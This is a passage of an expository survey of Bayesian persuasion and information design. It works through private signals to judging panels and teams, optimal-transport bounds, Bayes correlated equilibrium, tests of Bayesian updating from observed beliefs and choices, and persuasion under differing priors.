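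Kravchenko proved that exposed points can have arbitrarily many pairs, even for quadratic payoffs. Suppose the prior is 2/3, and the sender wants the agents to disagree but also wants their average belief to stay near the prior, with the payoff

$$(x_1-x_2)^2 - 4(x_1+x_2-2p)^2.$$

Setting $a = 1/5$ in the inequality from the sphere gives a maximum of $p(1-p)/5$, or 2/45. To reach it, the beliefs must add up to 1.4 in state 1 and 1.2 in state 0. The result is a distribution with seven pairs:

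| Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief | State | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2/42 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3/42 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 12/42 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 8/42 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 12/42 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 3/42 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2/42 |

Kravchenko calls this a *ladder distribution* because the pairs form a staircase on a graph, with one agent's belief changing at each step. No other distribution reaches the maximum. An agent could not hold a belief below 0.4 in state 1, since the other agent's belief would have to exceed 1. An agent with such a belief would therefore be certain of state 0, so the belief would have to be 0. The other agent's belief would then have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Repeating this argument up the staircase rules out every belief except 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and these beliefs determine the probabilities.

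If the sender's weight on keeping the average near the prior rises from 4 to 5.5, the optimal ladder has nine pairs, and at a weight of 7 it has eleven. At weights between these values, the ladder does not end exactly at a belief of 1, and the sender cannot reach the sphere's bound.

In 2024, Kravchenko described it as an open question whether any exposed point has no atoms. A theorem of Straszewicz and Klee implies that exposed points in any compact convex set of joint beliefs come arbitrarily close to every extreme point, including the distribution built from the tent map. But those exposed points might all have atoms, so the theorem doesn't settle the question. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) uses the same theorem for mean-preserving spreads in several dimensions, where some extreme points are not exposed.

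## Persuading several receivers through private signals

Suppose the prosecutor faces a panel of three judges and needs two of them to convict. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and each judge votes to convict if they believe the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If the prosecutor presents the evidence in open court, the judges share one belief, and the highest conviction rate is 60 percent, as with a single judge. If the prosecutor briefs each judge privately, the rate can reach 75 percent.

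To achieve this, the prosecutor tells all three judges "convict" whenever the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, with probability 9/14 the prosecutor tells two randomly chosen judges "convict" and the third "acquit", and otherwise tells all three "acquit". Each judge then hears "convict" with probability $9/14 \times 2/3 = 3/7$ if the defendant is innocent. This is the same as in the best investigation for one judge, so "convict" again leads to a belief of 0.5. But the panel convicts 9/14 of the innocent instead of 3/7, which gives a conviction rate of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 9/14 = 0.75$.

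No policy does better. Each judge votes to convict only if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so she can vote to convict at most three sevenths of innocent defendants. The panel therefore casts at most 9/7 votes against an innocent defendant on average. Since each conviction takes two votes, at most 9/14 of innocent defendants can be convicted.

### Public and private signals

The panel is an example of *first-order persuasion*, in which each receiver's payoff depends only on their own action and the state. Here, each judge wants to cast the right vote and does not care about the panel's verdict. Such a receiver can ignore everything in a signal except what it implies about the state. An indifferent receiver could still choose according to what others believe, so Arieli and colleagues consider only equilibria in which each receiver acts on their own belief. The sender's payoff can depend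 jointly on the state and everyone's actions, and we can write it as $v^\omega(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is receiver $i$'s belief.

If the sender uses only public signals, the receivers always have the same posterior $x$, and the sender's expected payoff is $\sum_\omega x(\omega)\,v^\omega(x, \dots, x)$. This payoff depends on a single belief, so the concave closure solves the sender's problem, as it does for one receiver. Herings, Karos and Kerman note in *Belief inducibility and informativeness* (2023) that a distribution of joint beliefs can come from public signals exactly when it is Bayes plausible and the receivers' beliefs are always identical.

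Private signals allow many more distributions. Herings and colleagues show that a combination of beliefs can occur with positive probability exactly when there is at least one state that every receiver considers possible. With a prior of 1/2, for example, one receiver can be certain of state 1 while another gives it a probability of 0.1, but this can happen with probability at most 1/18. The second receiver can hold a belief of 0.1 at most 5/9 of the time, because the state must be 0 on nine tenths of those occasions and is 0 only half the time overall. The first receiver can be certain of state 1 only on the remaining tenth, when the state is 1.

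### Why the joint beliefs are an obstacle

The sender can choose only among feasible joint distributions, and the exact feasibility conditions from the earlier sections are hard to optimise over. They require an inequality to hold for every pair of sets of beliefs when there are two receivers, and for every trading scheme when there are more than two. Some extreme points of the feasible set involve infinitely many combinations of beliefs, so the sender cannot work through a short list of candidates. This is why Arieli and colleagues, in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, call the structure of the feasible set the "main obstacle" to persuading several receivers.

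The concave closure of the sender's payoff over pairs of beliefs can exceed what the sender can achieve, because it is taken over every joint distribution with the right average, including infeasible ones. Suppose the prior is 1/2, and the sender receives 1 if the receivers' beliefs are (0,1) or (1,0) and 0 otherwise. The concave closure at (1/2,1/2) is 1, because that point is halfway between the two pairs. But the sender always gets 0, because two receivers who update correctly are never certain of opposite things.

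The error also occurs with a less demanding payoff. If the sender receives 1 whenever the beliefs are at least 0.9 apart, the concave closure is still 1, but the previous section's limit on large gaps implies that the sender can succeed at most 2/11 of the time.

### One state at a time

The joint beliefs are much easier to describe within each state. Let $\mu^\omega$ be the joint distribution of beliefs when the state is $\omega$, and let $\mu_i^\omega$ be the distribution of receiver $i$'s belief in that state. Arieli and colleagues prove that the distributions $\mu^\omega$ are feasible if and only if, for each receiver $i$, the distributions $\mu_i^\omega$ are feasible for that receiver alone. By the formula for one receiver, this means that

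$$\mu_i^\omega(x) = \frac{x(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

for some Bayes-plausible distribution $\lambda_i$. There is no condition on how the receivers' beliefs are related within a state.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because an information structure for the group also gives each receiver a signal of their own. For the other direction, suppose the condition holds. When the state is $\omega$, the sender draws a combination of beliefs from $\mu^\omega$ and privately tells each receiver their own number. The probability that receiver $i$ hears $x$ and the state is $\omega$ is $p(\omega)\,\mu_i^\omega(x) = x(\omega)\,\lambda_i(x)$. Adding over states gives $\lambda_i(x)$ as the overall probability of hearing $x$, so Bayes's rule gives

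$$\frac{x(\omega)\,\lambda_i(x)}{\lambda_i(x)} = x(\omega).$$

Each receiver therefore believes what they hear. The calculation uses only how often receiver $i$ hears $x$ in each state, so what the others hear at the same time does not matter.

The earlier limit on disagreement follows from this theorem. Take two receivers with a prior of 1/2 whose posteriors are each $r$ or $1-r$ with equal probability, where $r > 1/2$. The only constraint within a state is that each receiver leans towards the wrong state with probability $1-r$. They disagree only when exactly one of them leans the wrong way, which has probability at most $2(1-r)$, so they must agree with probability at least $2r-1$.

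When $r$ is close to 1, both receivers usually believe $r$ in state 1 and $1-r$ in state 0, however their errors are related. Their beliefs are therefore close to perfectly correlated when the two states are mixed. The complicated inequalities arise because an analyst who sees only this mixture has to work out whether it can be divided between the states. A sender does not face that problem, because the sender chooses the joint distribution of signals in each state.

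Arieli and colleagues point out that correlation is also free within each state if receivers care only about posterior means, but they know of no simple description of the distributions that one receiver's mean can have in each state. For finitely many states and means, the martingale couplings described earlier supply a linear test. If $\mu_i^y(m)$ is the probability that receiver $i$ has posterior mean $m$ in state $y$, the condition is

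$$\sum_y p(y)\,\mu_i^y(m)\,(y-m) = 0 \quad \text{for every } m.$$

The sender has more to choose with posterior means than with full beliefs, because the overall distribution of a receiver's posterior mean does not determine that mean's distribution in each state.

### Matching beliefs within each state

The theorem splits the sender's problem into two stages:

$$\max_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n}\; \sum_\omega p(\omega)\, \max_{\pi^\omega} \int v^\omega(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, d\pi^\omega.$$

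In the outer stage, the sender chooses a Bayes-plausible distribution $\lambda_i$ for each receiver, which determines how often each belief occurs in each state. In the inner stage, the sender decides which beliefs occur together. For each state $\omega$, the sender can choose any joint distribution $\pi^\omega$ that gives each receiver the distribution of beliefs implied by $\lambda_i$ in that state. The prosecutor can give each judge the same distribution of beliefs whether the signals are public or private. The prosecutor raises the conviction rate in the inner stage, by arranging for votes against innocent defendants to come in pairs.

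The inner stage is an *optimal transport* problem. The original version of this problem is to find the cheapest way to ship a good from producers to consumers, all at fixed locations. Here, receiver 1's beliefs replace the producers, receiver 2's beliefs replace the consumers, and the sender pairs them to earn the highest payoff. Each $\lambda_i$ affects the transport problems in all states, so the sender cannot solve them separately.

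The best matching is obvious when the payoff is *supermodular*, meaning that a stronger response from one receiver makes a stronger response from another more valuable. The sender then matches the highest responses with each other, the next highest with each other, and so on. If the payoff also treats all receivers alike and they respond to beliefs in the same way, the sender can give everyone the same distribution of beliefs without loss, by assigning the receivers' roles at random. Matching identical distributions from the top down gives everyone the same belief, so public signals are enough. Arieli and colleagues prove this for any number of receivers and states.

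The result applies to an agency that provides a service in two markets at a fixed price. Demand in each market equals the probability that consumers there assign to high quality, and the agency must meet it. If total demand is $q$, the service costs $\sqrt{q}$ when quality is high and a third of that when quality is low. The cost of adding demand in one market falls as demand in the other rises, so the payoff is supermodular. If the prior probability of high quality is at least 1/2, the agency should reveal nothing. If it is lower, the agency should publicly reveal low quality just often enough that consumers assign probability 1/2 to high quality when it reveals nothing. With a prior of 1/4, this policy leaves expected revenue unchanged but lowers the expected cost from about 0.354 to 0.333, because a small positive demand is expensive to serve relative to its size.

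### Upper limits from bets

For other payoffs, the sender can check a proposed policy by finding an upper limit, as with prices for one receiver. Suppose we find a number $V^\omega$ for each state and functions $\varphi_i^\omega$ such that, for all beliefs,

$$v^\omega(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le V^\omega + \sum_i \varphi_i^\omega(x_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_\omega x_i(\omega)\,\varphi_i^\omega(x_i) = 0.$$

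We can read $\varphi_i^\omega(x_i)$ as the payoff in state $\omega$ of a bet that depends on receiver $i$'s belief. By the second condition, the bet has zero expected value at that belief, like the bets Morris uses to test joint beliefs. If the beliefs are correct, each bet averages zero, so the sender's expected payoff is at most $\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,V^\omega$.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the lowest such limit equals the sender's best payoff if $v^\omega$ takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Their proof uses a zero-sum game in which one player chooses any joint distribution of beliefs in each state, feasible or not, and the other imposes a penalty if some receiver's beliefs are wrong. A minimax theorem then turns the first player's problem into finding the lowest limit.

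The bets show why the sender who wants beliefs of (0,1) or (1,0) gets nothing. Suppose each receiver's bet pays 1 in any state that the receiver considers impossible and 0 otherwise, so its expected value for the receiver is zero. Whenever the beliefs are (0,1) or (1,0), one receiver has ruled out the true state, so the bets cover the sender's payoff with $V^\omega = 0$ in both states.

With one receiver, we do not need to find the bets. If the payoff does not depend on the state, multiplying the inequality for each state by $x(\omega)$ and adding them up cancels the bets and leaves $v(x) \le \sum_\omega x(\omega)\,V^\omega$, the condition on the prices of states that Dworczak and Kolotilin use. With two receivers, the weights $x_1(\omega)$ cancel the first receiver's bets but not the second's, unless the two receivers have the same beliefs. The sender must then find a function for each receiver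 as well as a number for each state.

Arieli and colleagues also restate the result for continuous payoffs. The sender's best payoff is the lowest value at the prior among all payoff functions that lie on or above $v$ and make silence optimal from every prior. With one receiver and a payoff that does not depend on the state, silence is optimal from every prior exactly when the payoff is concave. With several receivers, silence is also optimal for many payoffs that are not concave, so the concave closure, which considers only concave functions, can be higher than the sender's best payoff.

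So finding the best way to correlate the beliefs can be harder than checking feasibility. Suppose there are two states and ten receivers, each with 11 possible beliefs. The sender's original problem has about 52 billion unknowns, one for each combination of state and beliefs. The search for bets has only about 220, so Arieli and colleagues suggest that it might be manageable even for large groups. But the inequality must still hold for each of the 52 billion combinations, so having fewer unknowns helps only if the payoff has structure that makes the inequalities quick to check.

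### Keeping up a team's morale

Arieli and colleagues' example of a manager with two workers illustrates the method. A project is good or bad with equal probability, and each worker's effort equals their belief that it is good. If the project is bad, the manager needs at least one worker to keep trying, so the manager's payoff is the higher of the two beliefs. If the project is good, the payoff does not depend on beliefs, and we can set it to 0.

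If the manager says nothing, both workers believe the project is good with probability 1/2, and the manager's expected payoff is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. At a shared belief $x$, the project is bad with probability $1-x$ and the manager then gets $x$, so the expected payoff is $x(1-x)$. No public signal can improve on 1/4 because this function is concave.

With private signals, the manager can encourage both workers when the project is good. When it is bad, the manager encourages one worker, chosen at random, and tells the other the truth. A worker hears encouragement with probability 1 if the project is good and 1/2 if it is bad, so it leads to a belief of 2/3:

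| Project | Worker 1's belief | Worker 2's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 2/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

One worker always believes 2/3 when the project is bad, so the manager's expected payoff is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$.

We can show that this is the maximum by measuring beliefs by their odds, $x/(1-x)$. When the project is bad, a worker holds belief $x$ with probability $2(1-x)\,\lambda(x)$. The worker's average odds in that state are therefore the sum of $2x\,\lambda(x)$ over beliefs below 1, which is at most $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. Within this limit on each worker's average, the manager does better by giving one worker odds of 2 and the other odds of 0 than by giving both odds of 1, because only the higher belief counts.

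The proof uses the inequality

$$x \le \frac49 + \frac19 \cdot \frac{x}{1-x},$$

which holds for every belief below 1, with equality at 2/3. The higher of the two beliefs is therefore at most 4/9 plus one ninth of the sum of both workers' odds. When the project is bad, this averages at most $4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3$, so the manager's expected payoff cannot exceed 1/3. In terms of bets, $V^\omega$ is 4/9 for a bad project and 2/9 for a good one, and each worker's bet pays one ninth of their odds if the project is bad and costs 1/9 if it is good.

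To do better than the 1/4 from silence, the manager has to vary the workers' beliefs when the project is bad. If each worker always held the same belief in that state, the limit on average odds would keep both beliefs at 1/2 or below, and the payoff could not exceed 1/4. Arieli and colleagues give about 0.29 for this case, but that would require one worker to hold a belief of 0.71 whenever the project is bad, which means odds of about 2.4 and violates their own condition.

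The same scheme works for larger teams. With $n$ workers, the manager encourages one at random when the project is bad, and an encouraged worker's belief is $n/(n+1)$. The expected payoff is $n/(2n+2)$, or about 0.45 for ten workers, which is again the maximum by the argument with odds.

This problem is simple because beliefs affect the manager's payoff in only one state. Arieli and colleagues prove that in any such problem with $n$ receivers and $k$ states, the sender needs at most $n(k-1)+1$ combinations of beliefs in that state. With two workers and two states, the limit is three, and the manager uses two.

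### When receivers draw no conclusions from each other

First-order persuasion can also describe receivers who affect each other, if they don't take this into account. In another example from Arieli and colleagues, a retailer knows whether an antique is worth 1 or 0. The owner will sell it for the value the owner expects it to have, and a buyer will pay the value the buyer expects. The retailer's average profit is half the average gap between their beliefs, so by a result in the previous section, the best policy is to inform one of them fully and the other not at all. With a prior of 1/2, the retailer can tell only the buyer the truth, buy the valuable antiques for 1/2 and sell them for 1. This earns 1/4 on average, but only if the owner infers nothing from the retailer's offer to buy.

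The same assumption lets Arieli and colleagues study two competing firms whose technology may be toxic. Each firm produces less if its rival produces more, or if it thinks toxicity is likely, because it then expects to be liable. Firm 1 is near a residential area, so the government wants it to cut production if the technology is toxic. If each extra unit of production does more harm than the last, the government should tell firm 1 the truth and firm 2 nothing. If the harm levels off, the government can do better by misleading firm 2 some of the time, so that firm 2 produces more and crowds out firm 1. In one numerical case, when the technology is toxic, firm 2 learns this about 44 percent of the time and otherwise puts the probability of toxicity at only 0.36.

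### When receivers' payoffs depend on each other

Now suppose the three judges care about the panel's verdict instead of their own votes. A judge's vote then matters only if the other two disagree. Under the prosecutor's policy, all three hear "convict" if the defendant is guilty, so no single vote matters. If the defendant is innocent and two judges hear "convict", each of those two votes decides the case. A judge who hears "convict" and expects the others to follow their instructions should therefore acquit, because the vote matters only if the defendant is innocent. The judge's belief in guilt is still 0.5, but it no longer determines the vote.

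In such a game, a receiver's whole *belief hierarchy* matters: their belief about the state, their belief about the others' beliefs, and so on. Herings and colleagues give an example in which two information structures produce the same joint beliefs about the state but different hierarchies. The prior is 1/2. Receiver 2 learns the state half the time and otherwise learns nothing. Receiver 1 never learns anything about the state, but in only one of the structures finds out whether receiver 2 knows it. A sender in a first-order problem is indifferent between the two structures, but a sender who wants receiver 1 to start an argument with receiver 2 is not, because receiver 1 may keep quiet when sure that receiver 2 knows the answer.

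The sender can often avoid describing these hierarchies by recommending actions, as in the problem with one receiver. Let $\sigma(a \mid \omega)$ be the probability of recommending the combination of actions $a$ in state $\omega$, and let $u_i$ be receiver $i$'s payoff. Receiver $i$ has no reason to disobey if, for each recommended action $a_i$ and each alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{\omega,\,a_{-i}} p(\omega)\,\sigma(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \omega)\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \omega) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, \omega)\big] \ge 0,$$

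where $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. Bergemann and Morris call a rule that meets these conditions a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so with finitely many states and actions, the best rule solves a linear program. The method also covers receivers who already have information, if the recommendations can depend on it.

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) illustrates the approach with a regulator who wants to prevent a run on a bank. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Suppose a depositor who stays gains 1/2 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, while one who runs gets 0. With one depositor, the regulator should always recommend staying if the bank is solvent and recommend it half the time if the bank is insolvent.

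Now add a second depositor, and let the payoff from staying change by $e$ if the other also stays. Suppose the regulator always tells both to stay when the bank is solvent. When it is insolvent, let $\beta$ be the probability that each depositor hears "stay" and $\kappa$ the probability that both do. Depositors obey "stay" if

$$\frac12 + e - \beta + e\kappa \ge 0.$$

If $e$ is positive, the regulator wants $\kappa$ to be as large as possible, which means giving both depositors the same message. If $e$ is negative, the regulator wants the messages to overlap as little as possible. The highest values of $\beta$ are:

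| Effect of the other depositor staying | Same message to both | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −0.1 | 0.364 | 0.400 |

This fits the general pattern that Bergemann and Morris describe, in which public signals suit games where each player wants to do what the others do, and private signals suit games where each wants to do the opposite. The regulator here counts only the expected number of runs, so correlation between the depositors' actions matters only because it changes what they are willing to do.

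The linear program assumes that receivers play the equilibrium the sender prefers. In the first row of the table, a depositor who hears the public message "stay" thinks the bank is solvent with probability 0.6. Staying is then worth 0 if the other depositor stays and −0.1 if the other runs. If each expects the other to run, both run, whatever the message. The panel of judges is a more extreme case. If the prosecutor always recommends conviction to all three, no single vote matters, so obeying is an equilibrium and the panel convicts everyone.

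If the sender cannot rely on receivers to play the equilibrium it prefers, recommendations are no longer enough, and the sender must again consider hierarchies of beliefs. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, characterise the distributions of hierarchies a sender can produce, and their method also works when receivers play the equilibrium worst for the sender. It divides any information structure into a public part and a private part. For each belief a public announcement could produce, the sender finds the best private information to add. The concave closure of the resulting payoff then gives the best public announcement.

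Private signals can reduce the sender's loss from unfavourable equilibria, but they usually cannot remove it in coordination games played once. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, show that the loss can disappear if players choose between two actions repeatedly, at random times. In their model, the sender stays silent while enough players choose the sender's preferred action, and releases public information if too many abandon it. This information is very likely to make players slightly more optimistic, with a small chance of making them more pessimistic. Players know that a series of such releases would bring them back to the preferred action, so they never have a reason to abandon it.

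## Observed beliefs and choices, and weaker assumptions

An analyst can use the feasibility conditions to test whether a record of beliefs or choices could have come from people who update by Bayes's rule.

### What the average belief can refute

Suppose a hospital records the probability a doctor assigns to infection before and after testing each of thousands of patients. If that probability is always 0.3 before the test but averages 0.4 afterward, the doctor cannot be a Bayesian who knows how often each result occurs.

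The doctor may still be making mistakes even if the later beliefs average 0.3. Suppose the doctor's belief moves only half as far as Bayes's rule requires. After the 80 percent accurate test from the first section, it rises to 0.466 instead of 0.632, or falls to 0.198 instead of 0.097. The average is still 0.3, because the correct movements average zero and halving them doesn't change that. To detect the mistake, the analyst needs to know which patients were infected. Among patients to whom the doctor gives a 46.6 percent chance of infection, about 63 percent are infected.

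The test is also much weaker if the analyst does not know what people think the signals mean. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers a large group of people who share a prior and receive separate signals about one fixed state. The state is H or L, and everyone starts at 0.5. Later, a quarter of the group gives H a probability of 0.8 and the rest are certain of H. Everyone has moved in the same direction, and the average belief is now 0.95. But they could all be Bayesians who thought a third signal was possible. Here is one model they might have in mind, with 64 equally likely cases:

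| Signal | Cases with state H | Cases with state L | Posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The posteriors in this model average 0.5, as they should. Nobody in the group happened to receive the third signal.

How much the analyst can refute depends on what the analyst assumes about such models:

| Assumption about people's model of the signals | What the beliefs must satisfy | Example |
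|---|---|---|
| It has the observed signal frequencies | The average posterior equals the prior | Refuted |
| It allows exactly the signals that occur | Some average of the observed posteriors, with positive weight on each, equals the prior | Refuted |
| None, except that it allows every signal that occurs | The average posterior is uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the prior | Consistent |

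Molavi attributes the second condition to Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, and proves the third. The third requires that, for some number $c$, the average posterior never gives any event more than $c$ times its prior probability. With finitely many states, this means only that people never assign positive probability to a state they had ruled out. If the prior gives every state positive probability, every distribution of posteriors satisfies the condition.

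With infinitely many states, the condition rules out a little more. Suppose the prior is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the average posterior assigns probability $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to each interval from 0 to $\varepsilon$. This is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the prior probability, a ratio that grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the beliefs violate the condition.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, Molavi supposes that people expected each observed signal only $1/c$ as often as it occurred, and gave the remaining probability to an imagined signal. The posterior after that signal is whatever makes the average posterior equal the prior. The condition ensures that this posterior contains no negative probabilities.

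Molavi concludes that the people in the example must have a wrong model of the signals, because they expected a signal that never arrived. But this compares what they expected before knowing the state with what happened in one state. If the state is H, the model in the table is correct, since it gives the first two signals probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. As with the doctor's beliefs about infected patients, correct beliefs need not average to the prior once the state is fixed. The average-belief test therefore needs data on many separate cases, such as many patients or defendants, not just many people who face the same case.

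If the analyst does know that everyone faced state 1, and assumes that they understood the signals, a different test applies. In state 1, a belief $x$ occurs with probability $x\,\tau(x)/p$, so the average odds against the truth are

$$\sum_{x>0} \frac{x\,\tau(x)}{p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x} = \sum_{x>0} \frac{(1-x)\,\tau(x)}{p} \le \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

On average, the odds against the truth cannot rise above their prior level. If everyone's belief in the true state fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the odds against it would rise from 1 to 1.5, so some of them must have misunderstood the signals or updated incorrectly.

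*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a standard result about *dynamic consistency*, which requires people to stick to the plan they made for each signal once it arrives. People who do this act like Bayesians with some model of the signals, though perhaps a wrong one. An analyst can therefore test for dynamic consistency by asking people to choose bets for each possible signal in advance, then checking whether they still want the same bets after the signal arrives.

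### What choices alone reveal

Analysts see choices more often than beliefs. Suppose a court convicts 40 percent of defendants, and convicts whenever the judge's belief in guilt is at least 0.5. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, asks what this implies about the share of defendants who are guilty, which is the prior. The judge's belief is between 0.5 and 1 for convicted defendants and between 0 and 0.5 for the others. The prior is the average of these beliefs, so it is at least $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.2$ and at most $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

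The same reasoning works if the analyst knows the prior but not the conviction rate. With a prior of 0.3, any rate up to 60 percent is possible, the limit in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If the rate were 70 percent, the analyst would have to be wrong about the prior, the standard of proof or the judge's rationality.

Information can explain how often a person takes each action if and only if there is a belief for each action at which that action is optimal, and these beliefs, weighted by how often the person takes each action, average to the prior. One belief per action is enough, for the same reason that a sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions.

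If the analyst knows the prior and the payoffs, a linear program can check this condition. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, look for explicit inequalities, which also show which priors and payoffs could fit the data. Let $\nu(a)$ be the frequency of action $a$, and $M(a)$ the set of beliefs at which it is optimal. The first inequality applies to every state $\omega$:

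$$\sum_a \nu(a) \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mu(\omega) \le p(\omega).$$

Each action requires at least some minimum belief in $\omega$, and the average of these minimums cannot exceed the prior. The second applies to every pair of actions $a'$ and $a''$:

$$\sum_a \nu(a) \max_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[u(a'',\omega) - u(a',\omega)] \ge E_p[u(a'',\omega) - u(a',\omega)].$$

Information can change which of two actions looks better, but the average advantage of one over the other must equal its advantage at the prior.

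Suppose a person tries to guess which of three states holds, and makes each guess a third of the time. To guess state 1, they must give it a probability of at least 1/3. The first inequality therefore requires each state to have a prior probability of at least 1/9. The probability of state 1 minus that of state 2 is at most 1 when the person guesses state 1, 0 when they guess state 2, and 1/2 when they guess state 3, since state 3 must then be at least as likely as state 1. These limits average 1/2, so the second inequality requires that no two prior probabilities differ by more than 1/2. A prior of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 satisfies the first inequality but violates the second.

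Both kinds of inequality are necessary for any finite number of states. Doval and Eilat (2023) stated in an earlier version of the paper, *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, that they were also sufficient. The 2025 version proves sufficiency only for up to three states. For more states, Doval and colleagues show that a finite list of inequalities still suffices, but they write out the list only for certain kinds of payoffs, including those of any choice between two actions.

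A sender can also learn from such data. In Rosenthal's example, a new prosecutor knows the 40 percent conviction rate but not the prior, while the judge knows the prior. The prosecutor can guarantee a rate of at least 40 percent by assuming the lowest possible prior, 0.2, and recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. If the prior is really 0.7, the same policy results in a conviction rate of 77.5 percent. With more than two states, there is usually no single lowest prior to plan for, and the prosecutor may not be able to guarantee the old rate.

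### Could a persuader have produced these choices?

Suppose the analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and sees how often the receiver takes each action in each state. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* studies when a sender with unknown preferences could have chosen the receiver's information. Any information would be consistent with a sender who did not care what the receiver did, so the theory assumes that the sender reveals nothing unless persuasion makes the sender strictly better off.

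The data must pass two tests. First, each action must be optimal at the belief that Bayes's rule gives for it. Second, it must be impossible to rearrange the receiver's beliefs so that each action remains equally frequent in each state, but the receiver is sometimes left at the prior when they were not before.

One of the paper's examples shows why such a rearrangement would be a problem. The prior is 0.5, and the receiver's belief is 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.8 with probability 1/4. The receiver's action at 0.4 is optimal at every belief from 0.2 to 0.6. The sender could split the belief of 0.4 into 0.2, with probability 1/3, and 0.5, with probability 2/3. The receiver would take the same action at both as at 0.4, so the split would change neither the frequency of each action in each state nor the sender's payoff. The receiver's belief would then equal the prior half the time, and otherwise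 be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The sender's original payoff is therefore halfway between the payoff from giving no information and the payoff from producing 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability. If the original policy was better than giving no information, producing only 0.2 and 0.8 would have been better still.

If the data cover only one set of available actions, this is the only way to fail the second test. Whenever the receiver takes an action that would also have been optimal at the prior, their belief must be as far from the prior in that direction as it can be while the action remains optimal. In the courtroom, where the prior is 0.3 and the judge acquits by default, acquitting even one guilty defendant therefore rules out persuasion. If the receiver chose from several sets of actions, the analyst can also rearrange beliefs across those sets, because the sender's preferences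 must explain all the choices at once.

The test is stricter for a sender who cares only about actions and not about the state, because the rearrangement then has to preserve only the overall frequency of each action. Suppose the court convicts exactly the guilty 30 percent. A sender who wanted correct verdicts could have arranged this, but one who cared only about verdicts could not, because the judge could also convict 30 percent of defendants at a belief of 0.5, acquit 20 percent at a belief of 0, and acquit the remaining 50 percent at the prior of 0.3.

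The second test needs a different form if payoffs depend only on the posterior mean, because a sender who gains from persuasion may still sometimes leave the receiver at the prior mean. Suppose the state is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the sender receives 1 if the posterior mean is at most 1/8 or at least 7/8, and 0 otherwise. One optimal policy sends one message for the lowest quarter of states, another for the highest quarter, and a third for the states in between. The middle message leaves the receiver at the prior mean of 1/2, and the sender's expected payoff is 1/2. Revealing nothing gives 0. The sender cannot drop the middle message, because means of 1/8 and 7/8 with equal probability are not a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* therefore works out separately when a sender gains in this setting and which posterior means the analyst has to check, and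 gives a revised pair of tests that is again exact.

### When sender and receiver start from different priors

Suppose the sender's prior probability of state 1 is 0.6 and the receiver's is 0.3, and both know that they disagree. Each still expects their own posterior to equal their own prior on average. But if the sender fully reveals the state, the sender thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the receiver will become certain of state 1, and so expects the receiver's belief to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 on average.

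Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, show that the two posteriors nevertheless determine each other. Let $p_S$ and $p_R$ be the priors of the sender and receiver, and $q_S$ and $q_R$ their posteriors after the same signal. Then

$$q_R(\omega) = \frac{q_S(\omega)\,r(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} q_S(\omega')\,r(\omega')}, \qquad r(\omega) = \frac{p_R(\omega)}{p_S(\omega)}.$$

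With two states, this is easier to see in odds. Bayes's rule multiplies both people's prior odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Here the sender's prior odds are 3/2 and the receiver's are 3/7, so the receiver's odds are always 2/7 of the sender's. If a signal raises the sender's belief to 0.8 (odds of 4), it raises the receiver's odds to 8/7, a belief of about 0.533.

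The link does not depend on which test the sender runs. It requires only that both people consider the same states possible and agree on the probability of each signal in each state. The distribution of the sender's posteriors therefore determines the joint distribution, and disagreement gives the sender no additional ways to move the receiver's beliefs. To find the best test, the sender writes the payoff as a function of $q_S$ alone and evaluates its concave closure at $p_S$.

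In the courtroom, suppose the judge's prior is still 0.3 but the prosecutor's is 0.6. The judge convicts when the prosecutor's belief is at least 7/9, so the prosecutor expects a conviction rate of up to $0.6/(7/9)$, about 77 percent. The same investigation as before achieves this rate, and the judge still expects a conviction rate of 60 percent.

Disagreement can also make persuasion worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. In Alonso and Câmara's main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals its expected benefit. With a common prior, no test could change the average effort. But suppose they disagree as follows:

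| Benefit of the project | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
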